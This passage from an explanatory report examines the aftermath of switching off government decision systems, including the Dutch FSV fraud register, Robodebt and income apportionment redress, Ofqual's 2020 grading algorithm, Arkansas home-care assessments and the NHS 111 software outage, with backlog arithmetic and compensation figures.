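| Seized cash, from the public prosecutor | June 2025 |
| Official reports from the Labour Inspectorate | 19 June 2025 |

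Staff handled these reports in a temporary manual process. The ministry acknowledged that it would need permanent software to handle the full volume, including the urgent reports. The authority was therefore "ready" in the sense that it had a lawful design, but it did not yet have the capacity to run that design at full scale.

By January 2026, the authority had restarted only five of the roughly forty types of report that PFMI had identified, according to the regulator. The regulator advised the authority to receive all reports at one central point, judge their reliability on arrival, delete useless ones immediately and record what each department did with the rest. The Ministerie van Financiën (2026) replied in February that, after three linked impact assessments, the process already followed these recommendations, but the authority was still taking reports only from government bodies.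 PFMI had never covered tips from private individuals and companies.

The newest account is *Actuele onderwerpen, moties en toezeggingen* (2026), an annex to a progress letter for a parliamentary debate on 3 September 2026. By then, six and a half years after switching off FSV, the authority had built a working application called FMI to receive the reports. Bodies including the military police and the Labour Inspectorate can now send them, and the authority is connecting more.

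The authority is avoiding a repeat of this gap with its other selection tools, the models and rules that pick out tax returns for manual review. In August 2025 the regulator objected that the criteria for more than half of them rested on general experience or lacked proper documentation, and that the authority did not regularly check them for discrimination. The authority left the tools running and began to test them, starting with the riskiest. The state secretary wrote in the March edition of *Actuele onderwerpen, moties en toezeggingen* (2026) that any that fail must be changed or taken out of use. By September none of the completed tests had led to a change, and the authority aimed to finish the rest by the end of 2027. Leaving the tools running protects tax collection, but if an untested tool discriminates, it may go on doing so for another year.

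### Why the repair took so long

The inspectorate used the failed fast track as a case study of the delay. Its researchers read the project's letters, memos, process descriptions and advice, and interviewed 15 staff. They made a timeline of meetings and decisions and compared how the people involved saw the project and each other. From this they built a causal diagram. The Inspectie belastingen, toeslagen en douane's *Causaal diagram* uses arrows to show which factors increase or reduce others, and separately marks delayed effects.

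Several of the causes in the diagram reinforced one another. After years of criticism, staff felt public pressure to respect privacy, but they also felt pressure to act on fraud, partly from the organisations that had sent the reports. Everyone interviewed supported both aims, but as the work dragged on they came to feel that they had to trade one against the other, which made decisions harder. Fear of breaking privacy law again made people cautious. Progress slowed further, which increased the outside pressure and used up the enthusiasm staff had at the start.

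Staff disagreed about how to handle urgent reports, though they never openly stated the disagreement as a choice. Some leaned towards handling these reports as soon as possible, with safeguards that might not yet meet every requirement of privacy law. Others wanted full compliance first, even if urgent reports had to wait longer. People's views tended to follow their jobs, with those who supervised businesses feeling the most pressure to act on fraud and those who guarded privacy feeling the most pressure to comply with the law.

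The authority's structure made such a disagreement hard to settle. It formally divides responsibility for privacy among three groups: the directorates that do the work, the central departments that set the standards, and the data protection officer's staff, who supervise. But people disagreed about who should be involved and when. One central department had nobody available when the project started, and staff in the operating directorates sometimes did work that belonged to the central departments. Many people were involved for only part of the project. Some believed that advisers had switched from approval to disapproval for no apparent reason, while others thought the advisers had been answering two different questions.

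The regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, had independently noticed part of this. In its *Herbeoordeling privacyorganisatie van de Belastingdienst* (2026), it recalled urging the ministry in December 2024 to clarify who did what in the tax authority's privacy organisation.

The inspectorate concluded that no single cause explained the delay and that fragmentation was the common thread. This is plausible, but 15 interviews about one failed project cannot show how much each factor contributed, and the inspectorate had no successful repair to compare it with. The state of the authority's records probably mattered more than the diagram suggests. PFMI found many different flows of reports, some central and some local, with no shared definitions, and the regulator found at least ten terms for such information in use at the authority. In 2023 the authority was doing the inventory that privacy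 law had required of it in 2018. Even a team that worked well together would have needed a long time to work out what all these reports were, where they went and what happened to the people named in them.

### What the gap cost

The inspectorate's study shows that reports of possible fraud went unprocessed, but it does not count them or measure how much tax the state lost as a result. The size of the backlog is not enough to work out the loss, because many of the reports in the 2023 sample were too vague to act on, and an ordinary audit may have caught some of the people named in the others.

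There are still good reasons to think the loss was real. The urgent reports came from professional investigators, so they were probably much better than the average tip. Dutch tax inspectors can generally reopen an income tax assessment for only five years, or twelve where foreign income or assets are involved. A report about 2019 income that went into the vault in 2020 was therefore nearly useless by 2025, unless the money was abroad or an inspector had found the problem some other way. But auditors can't trace this loss through past payments, as they could in Michigan, because a tax bill that is never sent leaves no transaction to examine.

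The benefit of the switch-off is also hard to quantify. It stopped staff from consulting a list that wrongly included many people, but it is unknown how many of them it spared from an unjustified check. In its draft report, the Inspectie belastingen, toeslagen en douane wrote that the old process led to wrongful effects, with some people checked more often than others and wrongly labelled as fraudsters. The inspectorate's table of comments on the draft, *Wederhoortabel bij reflectieverslag ‘De fraudeaanpak en privacy puzzel’*, records a change to the milder statement that, according to the regulator, this could happen.

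None of this makes the decision to switch off FSV wrong, because the authority could not lawfully keep using it and the regulator's findings were severe. But the gap did not have to last so long. PFMI's method of restarting one well-understood type of report at a time, beginning with the most reliable senders, required no technology that was missing in 2020. The first two types resumed ten months after the programme began and were processed manually. If the authority had started this way in the spring of 2020, it might have been processing its best reports by early 2021.

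### SyRI: a system that little depended on

Another Dutch fraud system, SyRI, ended with far less trouble three weeks before FSV was switched off. On 5 February 2020 the district court in The Hague struck down the legislation behind SyRI, and the government did not appeal.

SyRI ran only when a group of public bodies asked for a project, usually covering a particular neighbourhood. The software compared their records and listed addresses or people who might deserve investigation. Municipalities had tried it in only a handful of places, including districts of Rotterdam and Haarlem, and Rotterdam had already pulled out of its project in 2019. Switching SyRI off was very nearly safe, because no benefit payment or tax return needed its results to go through. The participating bodies still had their own inspectors and ways of finding fraud, so they could carry on as before.

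A lawful basis for this kind of data sharing was also slow to arrive. A broader law on data processing by partnerships of public bodies, which opponents nicknamed "Super SyRI", took effect on 1 March 2025, five years after the court's ruling and in the same month that the tax authority declared its new process ready. But no backlog of reports built up during the wait, because SyRI had never received a steady stream of them from outside.

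### DUO: replacing a risk profile with a random draw

The Dutch student-finance agency, DUO, depended on its system more than the users of SyRI did. Students who live away from their parents receive a larger grant, and DUO sends inspectors to check that they live at the address they gave. From 2012 it used a risk profile to help choose whom to check. The profile scored students on their age, type of education and how far they lived from their parents. Vocational students and those who lived close to their parents received higher risk scores.

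In June 2023 journalists reported that the students DUO accused of fraud came overwhelmingly from migrant backgrounds. The education minister suspended the profile, and DUO began selecting students at random. Investigators later confirmed that its checks had indirectly discriminated against students with a migrant background.

Random selection is a good fallback for this kind of work because it requires little. DUO already had inspectors and a list of everyone who received the larger grant. It needed no other information about students to draw names, so it had no new criteria to justify. The number of checks depended on how many visits the inspectors could make, so no backlog could build up. This was useful because the number of recipients rose after the government brought back the basic grant for students in higher professional and university education in September 2023.

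Inspectors who visit students at random find less fraud per visit than they did with the old profile, if the profile worked at all. In an invented example, 5% of students with the larger grant are not entitled to it, and inspectors can make 1,000 visits. A random draw should find about 50 of these students and send inspectors to 950 honest ones. If a profile raised the success rate to 15%, the same visits would find 150 and disturb 850 honest students. The random draw finds 100 fewer cases, but it gives each honest student the same small chance of a visit, whatever their background. It removes bias only from the selection, because an inspector can still treat people differently at the door.

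Random visits also let an agency estimate the rate of misuse among all recipients, while a profile's results cover only the people it selects. In the example, finding 50 cases in 1,000 random visits would give DUO an estimate of 5%, with a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. An agency that later wants to introduce a new profile needs the random results to test whether the profile finds more misuse than random selection, and whether it selects one group more often than that group's actual rate of misuse would justify.

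Auditing businesses at random could not have solved the tax authority's problem. Random audits would be a reasonable replacement for a faulty model that selects tax returns, but FSV also held specific information that people had sent in. When a labour inspector reports that a named employer is paying exploited workers in cash, a random sample of employers will almost certainly miss that employer. To act on the report, the tax authority would have had to receive it, store an accusation against an identifiable person and decide what to do about it, and it had no lawful process for doing so.

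## Past decisions that remain after a system is switched off

Switching off a system stops new decisions but leaves the old ones in force. Finding and correcting the wrong ones, and compensating the people they hurt, can take far longer than the shutdown. The Dutch tax authority turned off its fraud register in an evening, but it then had to inform the people on it and work out how being listed had affected them. In Michigan, more than eight years passed between the end of MiDAS's automatic findings and a court's approval of the settlement for people the system had wrongly accused.

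A debt notice is an agency's decision, even if software worked out the amount. In practice people have to pay until the agency, a tribunal or a court withdraws the notice. A separate program often collects the money, so deductions from someone's benefits can continue after the program that calculated the debt has stopped. A penalty can also affect later decisions, such as whether someone is eligible for other help. Copies of records can remain too. Erasing the Dutch register, for example, would not have erased the lists of names in staff emails. The hardest decisions to correct are those that gave somebody else something scarce, such as a university place.

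### How Robodebt turned a year's wages into a debt

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Claimants report their earnings to Centrelink, the government's welfare service, which reduces the payment if they earn more than a set amount. But the tax office often has only the total an employer paid someone over a whole year.

Robodebt, which ran from about July 2015 to November 2019, divided the tax office's total for a person's income evenly among the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the two did not match, the person had to explain why. Beach (2026), the judge who approved the latest settlement, writes in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* that when people did not send enough information, the government decided that they owed a debt and could take it from their future benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts.

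Suppose a benefit pays $550 a fortnight and claimants lose 50 cents for every dollar they earn above $100. (These rates are invented and simpler than the real ones.) A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing. She then loses her job and draws the full benefit for the other 13 fortnights, a total of $7,150. She has reported everything correctly and owes nothing. But her tax record shows $26,000 for the year, which averages $1,000 a fortnight. On that income she would have lost $450 of benefit each fortnight, so the software calculates that Centrelink overpaid her by 13 times $450, or $5,850.

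Averaging income is accurate for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but it can be badly wrong for the many people on benefits who have casual jobs or claim for only part of a year.

### What the shutdown left in place

In November 2019 the Australian government stopped raising debts from averaged tax data alone. By then it had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Its records still listed more than A$1 billion as owed, and stopping the software did not cancel those debts.

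The government announced refunds in May 2020, half a year after the shutdown. It also reduced the unpaid debts to zero. The law firm Maurice Blackburn says the promise to repay about $751 million was separate from the class action that claimants had begun in November 2019. During that case, the government admitted that it had no proper legal basis for demanding debts based on averaged tax data, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021).

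A refund returns what someone paid, but it does not cover interest on a loan they took out to pay it or compensate for their distress. The $112 million class action settlement, which the court approved in June 2021, covered a small part of these losses. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes the sum, which included legal costs, as interest for certain members of the group. Those members received their payments in 2022.

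A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, then examined the scheme and reported in July 2023. It obtained evidence that the claimants' lawyers had not seen, including legal advice from before the scheme began that averaging would be unlawful. In 2024, Nathan Knox and David Mandell asked the court for permission to appeal against the settlement, arguing that the new evidence made it unfair. The evidence also supported a more serious claim, misfeasance in public office, which applies to officials who know they are exceeding their powers or don't care whether they are.

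The government settled again in September 2025. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) sets out the terms: $475 million in compensation, up to $13.5 million for legal costs and up to $60 million to run the scheme. On 23 June 2026 Beach set aside the 2021 orders and approved the new settlement. He also cut the share for the company that financed the case to $35 million, from the $71.25 million it and the claimants had proposed.

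About 125,000 people registered, according to SBS. The remaining $440 million or so averages around $3,500 each, but the scheme does not divide it equally. People who had paid a debt based wholly on averaging could choose a fixed payment, estimated in the notice at between $750 and $1,750. Those who want more can ask for an individual assessment, with a limit of $20,000 for distress that followed a financial loss and $50,000 for personal injury, including psychiatric illness. If a debt contributed to someone's death, close relatives who became ill as a result can also claim.

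The people with the worst injuries will wait longest. As of October 2026, Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* schedules fixed payments from that month to March 2027 and the first individually assessed payments for mid-2028. The assessed payments will start more than eight years after Robodebt was shut down, which is about twice as long as it operated. The refunds, cancelled debts and two settlements total about $2.4 billion.

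Compensation can cause problems with benefits. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that in September 2026 the government promised a law to exempt the payments from tax and income tests. Claimants must still tell Centrelink, the agency that wrongly pursued them, about changes in their savings, including any compensation they bank.

### Income apportionment, an older method

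The new settlement pays nothing to people whose only debts came from payslips or other information they sent in after a Robodebt notice. Those debts did not depend on averaged tax data, but many were probably still unlawful because staff had used a method called income apportionment. Klapdor explains in *Miscalculation*, a briefing for Australia's Parliamentary Library, that this practice was separate from Robodebt and much older, dating back to at least 1991.

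Apportionment was a way to deal with payslips whose pay periods did not match Centrelink's benefit fortnights. Matthew Chaplin, for example, worked irregular shifts at a grocery store in 2014 and 2015 while studying. His benefit fortnights began on a Thursday, but his employer's pay weeks ran from Monday to Sunday, so every second pay week began in one benefit fortnight and ended in the next. His payslips did not show which days he had worked.

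When a pay week had three days in one fortnight and four in the next, staff using apportionment divided the week's pay by seven and assigned three days' worth to the earlier fortnight and four to the later one. If Chaplin had earned $210 that week, they would have counted $90 in the earlier fortnight and $120 in the later. But if he had worked only on the Saturday, all $210 belonged in the later fortnight.

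Moving $90 of income from one fortnight to another often makes no difference to what a person owes. It creates a debt if the person could have earned the money in the first fortnight without losing any benefit, but each extra dollar in the second reduces the payment. It can also make a debt smaller. In Klapdor's example of a casual worker, apportionment produced an overpayment of $62.70 over two fortnights. Robodebt's errors could be far larger because it spread income over months, without evidence of when the person had earned it.

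The practice ended for new earnings on 7 December 2020, when a change meant to simplify income reporting took effect. Senators began to question it around the same time, and in early 2021 the tribunal that heard benefit appeals rejected it in several cases but accepted it in others. Services Australia, the agency that runs Centrelink, stopped raising debts for the earlier period in mid-2021 and paused some reviews. It did not pause collection until October 2023, so for more than two years people kept repaying debts that might have been based on the disputed method.

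By November 2024 the agency had paused debt recovery for 100,360 people and reviews or appeals for 11,451. It also had about 90,000 "undetermined" debts, possible overpayments that it had not yet investigated.

Pausing a debt is less harmful than collecting it, but the debt remains on the person's record. Some people told the agency that an unresolved debt had affected a loan application, a job or the settlement of a relative's estate. The Department of Social Services' *Resolution Approach to Income Apportionment*, an analysis of the government's options, estimated this harm at $196 million a year. It assumed that each of 160,000 paused cases reduced someone's quality of life by 0.5% and valued a year of life at $245,000. Nobody had measured the 0.5%, so the $196 million shows only that a small harm to each of many people can be large in total.

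### Three million people and six options

The department estimated that apportionment might have affected 5.5 million debts, worth $4.4 billion and belonging to about 3 million people. The debts were 19 years old on average, and people had already repaid 97% of them. Staff could not tell which debts were wrong without opening each file.

Services Australia therefore checked a sample of 970 debts and found that it had used apportionment in 614. It had enough information to recalculate 409 of these. The correct debt was lower in 272 cases and higher in 126. In 29 of the 272, the person owed nothing or was owed money. The median change was less than $100. The sample covered only debts since 2003. Staff did not ask employers or banks for missing records, so the debts they could not recalculate may have differed from those they could.

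The department compared six options. Its cost figures measure the time that claimants, businesses and community organisations would spend on the process over ten years, not what the government would pay. The table also lists the main effects on the budget and staff.

| Option | Cost of the public's time | Main effect on the government |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the cases paused | No estimate | About 160,000 cases stay unresolved |
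| Waive every potentially affected debt | Saves $18.2 million | About $4 billion in refunds |
| Recalculate every affected debt | $1,422 million | Thousands of staff for many years |
| Validate the old method by law | $2.8 million | Almost no new work or payments |
| Validate it and waive up to $200 of each paused debt | Saves $3.57 million, before the $2.8 million for validation | At most $32 million |
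| Validate it and offer payments on application | $55.9 million, plus the $2.8 million for validation | Roughly $200 million |

The $32 million and $200 million figures are rough calculations from the department's case numbers and payment sizes. For the last option, the department expected applications for 1.6 million debts, of which about a million would qualify, mostly for $200 or less.

Recalculating all the debts looks as impractical as the department said. It estimated that a simple debt would take 7.5 hours and a complex one 30. If apportionment affected 63% of the 5.5 million debts, the work would take 26 million hours even if all of them were simple, or a year's work for about 16,000 people. Staff would also have to send 2.6 million requests to employers and banks, some of which have closed or no longer have the records. New claimants would wait longer for their payments.

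Waiving all the debts would be generous to the people who had been overcharged, but most of the money forgiven would be owed by others. In over 90% of the recalculated cases, the person still owed something. The Australian Council of Social Service, a welfare advocacy body, nevertheless wanted the government to waive all the debts, and the national Ombudsman suggested that the government consider a large-scale waiver.

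The department preferred validation with payments. Its senior officials scored each option from −3 to +3 for every affected group, and validation with payments had the highest total, 2. Validation alone scored 1, a full waiver −1 and full recalculation −8. These totals should not carry much weight, because the department was judging remedies for its own mistake and gave employers and banks the same weight as people with wrongly calculated debts.

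The list also left out the sensible compromise of recalculating only the 148,000 debts that people had not finished repaying. These averaged $7,880, compared with $810 for all potentially affected debts. At the same 7.5 to 30 hours each, recalculating them would have taken between about 700 and 2,700 staff-years, far less than reopening everything. The department also didn't assess waiving these debts in full, as the legal advocacy group Economic Justice Australia had proposed. The nearest option on the list was the waiver of up to $200.

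### What Parliament and the courts decided

Parliament adopted the department's preferred option in December 2025. The law covers income earned between 1 July 1991 and 6 December 2020, and validates past calculations that would have been "invalid merely because income apportionment was used" (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025). The government can therefore keep what people have repaid and continue collecting what they still owe (Victoria Legal Aid, *High Court decision provides important clarity for up to three million people*, 2026).

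In return, people can apply for a payment for each affected debt from 20 September 2003 onwards. Services Australia's *Income Apportionment Resolution Scheme* gives the scale:

| Total debt | Payment |
|---|---|
| Less than $200 | The full amount |
| $200 to $1,999 | $200 |
| $2,000 to $4,999 | $400 |
| $5,000 or more | $600 |

These payments more than cover the typical error, but not every error. The debts in the sample that fell did so by about 20% of their total value. Someone whose $10,000 debt was 20% too high has lost $2,000 and can get $600. Anyone who accepts a payment also gives up the right to sue over the use of apportionment in that debt. The department argues that large debts were more likely to rise or to fall only slightly. That is a fair defence of the average result, but the person in this example would still be $1,400 short.

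Applications opened on 30 January 2026 and close on 29 January 2027, with a possible extra year in special circumstances. The agency expects to finish processing them by June 2029. The department predicted that about 900,000 of the 3 million people would apply. Most of the others will probably never know they could have applied, since they paid off a small debt years ago and have no reason to look it up. Legal Aid NSW's *Statement on calculating social security debts* (2026) called for a six-year limit on debt recovery, which the Royal Commission had also recommended. A limit would spare future claimants from having to find payslips from a decade earlier.

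The courts considered a narrower question in Chaplin's case. In 2019 the department demanded $911.98 from him after finding that he had reported his take-home pay instead of his gross pay. The tribunal eventually reduced this to $806.16. The dispute in the higher courts was about what the department should do instead of apportionment when it knew that someone had received wages but could not tell when he had earned them. Chaplin argued that it could not count such wages at all. If he had been right, many debts based on undated payslips would have shrunk or disappeared.

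The Full Court of the Federal Court rejected his appeal on 15 July 2025. Michael Lye, the department's secretary, then announced that staff would restart the paused work. On 17 June 2026 the High Court of Australia unanimously agreed with the result. Its judgment summary, *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services & Anor* (2026), says that if officials cannot establish when someone earned the money, they must count it in the fortnight in which they are satisfied that the person received it.

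Parliament, rather than either court, made apportionment lawful. The rulings gave the department a lawful way to recalculate old debts, but by June 2026 the new law had removed most of the need to do so. The department and people with paused debts had waited years for rulings that the department then hardly used.

### A-level grades and the algorithmic imprint

Some automated decisions are harder to reverse than a payment. In spring 2020 the British government cancelled A-levels, the exams that most English school-leavers use to apply to university, because of the pandemic. Ofqual, England's exam regulator, asked schools to grade and rank their students in each subject. Its algorithm then estimated the spread of grades for each school, mainly from the school's past results, and assigned them to students by rank. In large classes the teachers' grades had little effect on the results.

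Students received their results on 13 August. The algorithm had lowered nearly 40% of the teachers' grades in England, and students protested. On 17 August the government and Ofqual abandoned the algorithm and gave each student the teacher's grade, or the algorithm's grade if that was higher.

By the time the algorithm's grades were withdrawn, universities had already used them to fill their courses. UCAS, the British university admissions service, estimated that about 15,000 students rejected by their first-choice university now met its conditions. Universities could not fairly take places away from the students they had just accepted. The government lifted its limit on student numbers and funded more places in medicine and other courses, but universities could not add laboratories or bedrooms quickly enough, so some students had to wait a year or go elsewhere.

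After the correction, about 38% of A-level grades in England were an A or A*, compared with about 25% the year before. Selective universities had to honour more offers than they had planned for, and some less selective ones lost students to them. Applicants the following year had fewer places to compete for, because universities had already promised some to people from 2020. Reversing the grades was still right, but doing so before results day would have avoided much of this disruption, because universities had not yet allocated the places.

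In *The Algorithmic Imprint* (2022), Ehsan, Singh and colleagues studied the effects of the same events in Bangladesh, where many students at English-language schools take A-levels run by British exam boards. They define an algorithmic imprint as the effects that remain after an organisation removes an algorithm. Over more than a year, they conducted 47 interviews to reconstruct what had happened and how it affected students, teachers and parents. They found imprints on infrastructure, social relations and individual lives.

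The infrastructure built around a system is the least obvious thing that remains after it is switched off. Exam boards had collected teachers' grades and rankings to feed a statistical process. When the boards dropped the process, they kept the grades, which alone now determined students' results. Withdrawing the algorithm could not restore exam results, because no exams had been held. Students who had prepared with private tutors still fitted badly into a process that relied on schools to judge them. Teachers who had graded and ranked their own students still had to face them and their parents.

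The 47 interviews, all from one country, are evidence that effects like these persisted and of how people experienced them, but not of how common they were. The idea of an imprint is also very broad. Some of the disruption came from the pandemic and the cancelled exams and would have happened without any algorithm. The idea is most useful to an agency planning a withdrawal as a prompt to list everything built around a system, including the data collected for it and the decisions other organisations have based on its output.

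### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands has also tried to provide much larger redress per person. Until 2019 the Dutch benefits office, then part of the tax authority that ran FSV, wrongly treated many parents as fraudsters. It often demanded back a whole year of childcare benefit over a small mistake, which could leave a family owing tens of thousands of euros. A risk model helped staff choose which applications to check, partly based on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. But officials and a very strict reading of the law caused much of the harm, so the cost of redress can't be attributed to the model alone.

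In December 2020 the government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wronged. The flat sum was meant to get money to families quickly, without making them prove their losses. Nearly 70,000 parents applied, and by 2025 the government had recognised about 40,000 of them as victims. Its budget grew from about €500 million at the start to more than €7 billion by 2024, and the estimates have risen since. €7 billion is about €175,000 for each recognised parent, although the total also covers payments to children, the cancellation of other debts and the programme's running costs.

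Even with the flat payment, officials had to assess each case to decide who was a victim, and parents who had lost more than €30,000 had to show how much. Some had lost homes or businesses, and years later the office was trying to establish what would have happened to them without the false debt. Australia's second Robodebt settlement has the same two-stage design, with the most complicated losses left until last, but the sums are much smaller.

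### Moral repair

*After Harm* (2025), an article in *Science and Engineering Ethics*, uses the concept of the algorithmic imprint to argue that neither switching off a harmful system nor reversing its decisions is enough. It calls for moral repair, philosophers' term for restoring a relationship after one side has wronged the other. This usually involves admitting the wrong, accepting responsibility for it and giving the injured person reason to trust again.

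Beach wrote that "no monetary compensation could ever be adequate" for the suffering Robodebt caused. Many claimants wanted officials to admit what they had known, and the 2020 refunds did not provide that. The Royal Commission did much more to meet this demand, because it questioned ministers and senior officials in public. The new settlement contains no admission of liability. Attorney-General Michelle Rowland called the scheme "illegal and immoral" when she announced the settlement in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, but she was describing the work of the opposing political party.

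One objection to moral repair is that it takes staff and attention away from the service. Officials who trace old mistakes and explain them to the people affected have less time to process new claims. Contacting people can also upset them, especially if they had never heard of the mistake. These objections are convincing for a $60 error in a debt that someone repaid in 2006. They are much weaker for Robodebt, where people already knew what had happened to them, or for someone who is still repaying thousands of dollars.

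Some forms of repair are also inexpensive. The Ombudsman recommended that letters about apportionment clearly explain the problem and apologise for the unlawful calculations and the delays, and the department says it has done this. But when Services Australia tested its letters on groups of customers, it found apportionment difficult to explain, and customers who don't understand the error will get little from an apology for it.

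## Returning the work to people: eligibility and triage

New cases keep arriving while some staff correct old decisions. An agency can suspend a fraud check for a week or, as DUO did, replace a risk profile with random visits. But everyone who applies for home care needs a decision, and everyone who calls a medical advice line needs advice. When software that does this work stops, people usually have to take over all of it.

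### How a backlog grows and shrinks

Fallback capacity determines how fast work piles up. If A cases arrive each day and staff can handle only S of them to an acceptable standard, the backlog after T days is (A − S) × T. For example, if 1,000 cases arrive each day and staff can handle 400, the backlog grows by 600 cases a day and reaches 18,000 after 30 days.

Returning to the old speed does not help these people, because staff have to handle each day's new cases as well as the old ones. If capacity rises to C, only C − A is available for the backlog, so clearing it takes (A − S) × T ÷ (C − A) days. With a capacity of 1,200 a day, staff clear 200 old cases daily and need 90 days to finish, so a one-month gap disrupts the service for four months in total. With a capacity of 1,100, clearing the backlog would take 180 days, and with 1,000 it would never shrink.

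If staff take cases in order of arrival, people who apply on the twelfth day wait longest in this example, at 18 days, and the average wait over the four months is nine days. Doubling the gap to 60 days doubles both the backlog and the time needed to clear it, which quadruples the total time people spend waiting. An extra worker therefore helps far more in the first week than in the third month.

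The formula holds if cases arrive steadily, nobody gives up, and S stays constant. But S falls when staff have to stop deciding cases to answer calls from people asking why they are still waiting. Managers can raise S by telling staff to hurry, but staff will then make more wrong decisions.

### Arkansas: nurses without an approved method

In 2018 S fell to zero for new applicants to ARChoices, a Medicaid home-care programme in Arkansas, although the state still had nurses who could assess them. The programme served about 8,800 people. It pays for help with tasks such as dressing and bathing, so that people disabled enough for a nursing home can stay in their own homes.

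Until 2016, nurses used their judgement to set each person's hours of care. The state then merged two older programmes into ARChoices and began setting hours with an algorithm, which sorted people into groups by their diagnoses and their answers to questions about their needs. For most people the maximum was now under 40 hours a week, compared with 48 or 56 under the older programmes.

Seven recipients sued in January 2017. They said the change had cut their hours by an average of 43%, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). Judge Wendell Griffen temporarily barred the state from reducing these seven people's hours, and the state supreme court upheld his order in November 2017.

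On 14 May 2018 Griffen extended the ban to everyone, barring the Arkansas Department of Human Services from using the algorithm until it had adopted the rule correctly. According to the department's *Court Ordered Information*, he did so because the department had not properly told the public what it was changing when it adopted the algorithm. The decision did not settle whether the algorithm allotted hours fairly.

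Legal Aid of Arkansas, which represented the recipients, asked that nurses be allowed to decide again. The department consulted the federal Medicaid agency. An official there replied on 12 June that the agency had approved no alternative to the algorithm and "would not approve a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*. The federal government paid about 70% of the programme's cost and could withhold the money if the state broke its terms. Legal Aid's lawyer, Kevin De Liban, called the department's letter "very short and slanted" and pointed out that nurses had used their discretion for years.

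They had, but under the two older programmes, which expired when ARChoices began. The department says federal officials approved ARChoices on the understanding that it would use an objective tool. When the state agreed to this in 2016, it made its fallback unlawful, or at least very risky to use, and it seems not to have arranged another.

The department first tried to bring the algorithm back with an emergency rule. Griffen suspended the rule within days and held the department in contempt of court. (The state supreme court overturned the contempt finding in April 2019.) The department said it now had no approved way to enrol people or carry out annual reassessments of those already in the programme. The backlog figures come from the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette and Associated Press (2018).

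| Date in 2018 | Applications waiting | Reassessments overdue |
|---|---|---|
| 11 June | 870 | 1,360 |
| 25 June | More than 1,100 | 1,400 |
| 31 August | 1,869 | 2,411 |
| About 8 October | Almost 2,400 | More than 2,800 |

With S at zero, the backlog should grow by A each day. From 11 June to 8 October it grew fairly steadily, by about 13 applications a day. At that rate, the four weeks between the ruling and 11 June account for fewer than 400 of the first 870, so the department was probably already several hundred applications behind when the judge ruled. Any agency planning a withdrawal should therefore add its existing backlog to the formula.

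During the freeze, new applicants got no hours of care. Luke Mattingly, who ran an agency for older people, agreed with critics that the algorithm's cuts were wrong, but said the freeze was keeping elderly people from getting the help they needed to live at home. For someone with no care, even 30 hours "still goes a long way", he argued in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Panel backs DHS rules for awarding care*. People already in the programme were better placed because the department could not use the algorithm to cut their hours further. But in June the department was still waiting to hear whether it could keep serving those whose reassessments were overdue.

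The department held five public hearings in July. Legislators approved the new rule in September, although one of their chairmen said it was not the system they wanted. Griffen lifted his ban on 8 October, which allowed the department to use the algorithm again. If the department could then process twice as many applications as arrived, it would have cleared the backlog in about six months.

In January 2019 the state switched to a method in which nurses working for a contractor, Optum, asked each person up to about 400 questions (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Gauge cuts Medicaid assisted living eligibility*). By April Legal Aid had heard from about 30 people who had lost their place in ARChoices because their needs were rated too great or too small under the new assessment (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Justices overturn contempt of court*).

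Much of this was avoidable. Adopting the rule properly took about four months once the department started in June. In November 2017, six months before the ban, the state supreme court had already upheld Griffen's finding that the recipients were likely to win. The department could have redone the public notice then, or asked federal officials what it might use if it lost. The chief justice, who dissented from the 2019 decision, similarly wrote that when the department declared an emergency, it gave no sign of having asked about any other method.

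### Oregon: replacing a score that staff only consulted

Oregon's child-welfare agency had an easier task, because its staff had never stopped making the decisions. When someone reports suspected abuse, a screener decides whether to assign the report for investigation or close it. From December 2018, some screeners could also see a risk score that a statistical model calculated from the state's child-welfare data. Only 11 screeners had access in the first months, according to the Oregon Department of Human Services' *Safety at Screening Research Brief*.

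In May 2022 the agency announced that it would drop the tool, which it planned to do by the end of June. The replacement was Structured Decision Making, a standard procedure in which screeners answer set questions about each family. Many other child-welfare agencies already used this procedure.

The announcement came a few weeks after the Associated Press had reported on possible racial bias in a similar tool in Pennsylvania. Ron Wyden, a US senator for Oregon who had raised the same concern, welcomed the decision (PBS, *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases*). The agency's spokesman denied any connection, telling Willamette Week that the agency had chosen in 2021 to replace its screening process and that the score did not fit the new one (*Oregon Department of Human Services Ends Its Use of Child Abuse Risk*, 2022). The 2021 date supports his account, but the agency's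 stated aims for the new process included equity, so bias can't have been irrelevant.

Losing the score probably had little effect on how many reports screeners could handle in a day, because they took the same calls as before and had only consulted the score. The risk was that they would make worse decisions, closing more reports about children in danger or sending investigators to more families who had done nothing wrong. The agency announced the switch before making it, so coverage at the time could not show whether this happened. A proper test would follow children whose reports screeners closed under each method and compare how many later came to harm.

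### NHS 111: a month on paper

England's urgent medical advice line, NHS 111, lost its Adastra software without warning at 7am on Thursday 4 August 2022, after criminals attacked the supplier, Advanced. About 85% of NHS 111 providers used Adastra, the trade journal HSJ (2022) reported. The software normally applied the medical protocols automatically. Without it, call handlers had to work through lists of protocols themselves, write the details on paper and advise patients whose records they couldn't see.

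National statistics for the month appear in NHS England's *Integrated Urgent Care, England Aggregate Data Collection, August 2022* (2022).

| Measure | July 2022 | August 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Calls received per day | 60,000 | 49,400 |
| Calls answered within 60 seconds | 43.3% | 51.8% |
| Average time to answer | 394 seconds | 411 seconds |
| Calls abandoned | 16.3% | 16.7% |
| Triaged callers who spoke to a clinician | 44.7% | 43.4% |
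| Triaged calls referred to an ambulance | 10.8% | 11.2% |
| Triaged calls sent to an emergency treatment centre | 11.2% | 12.2% |

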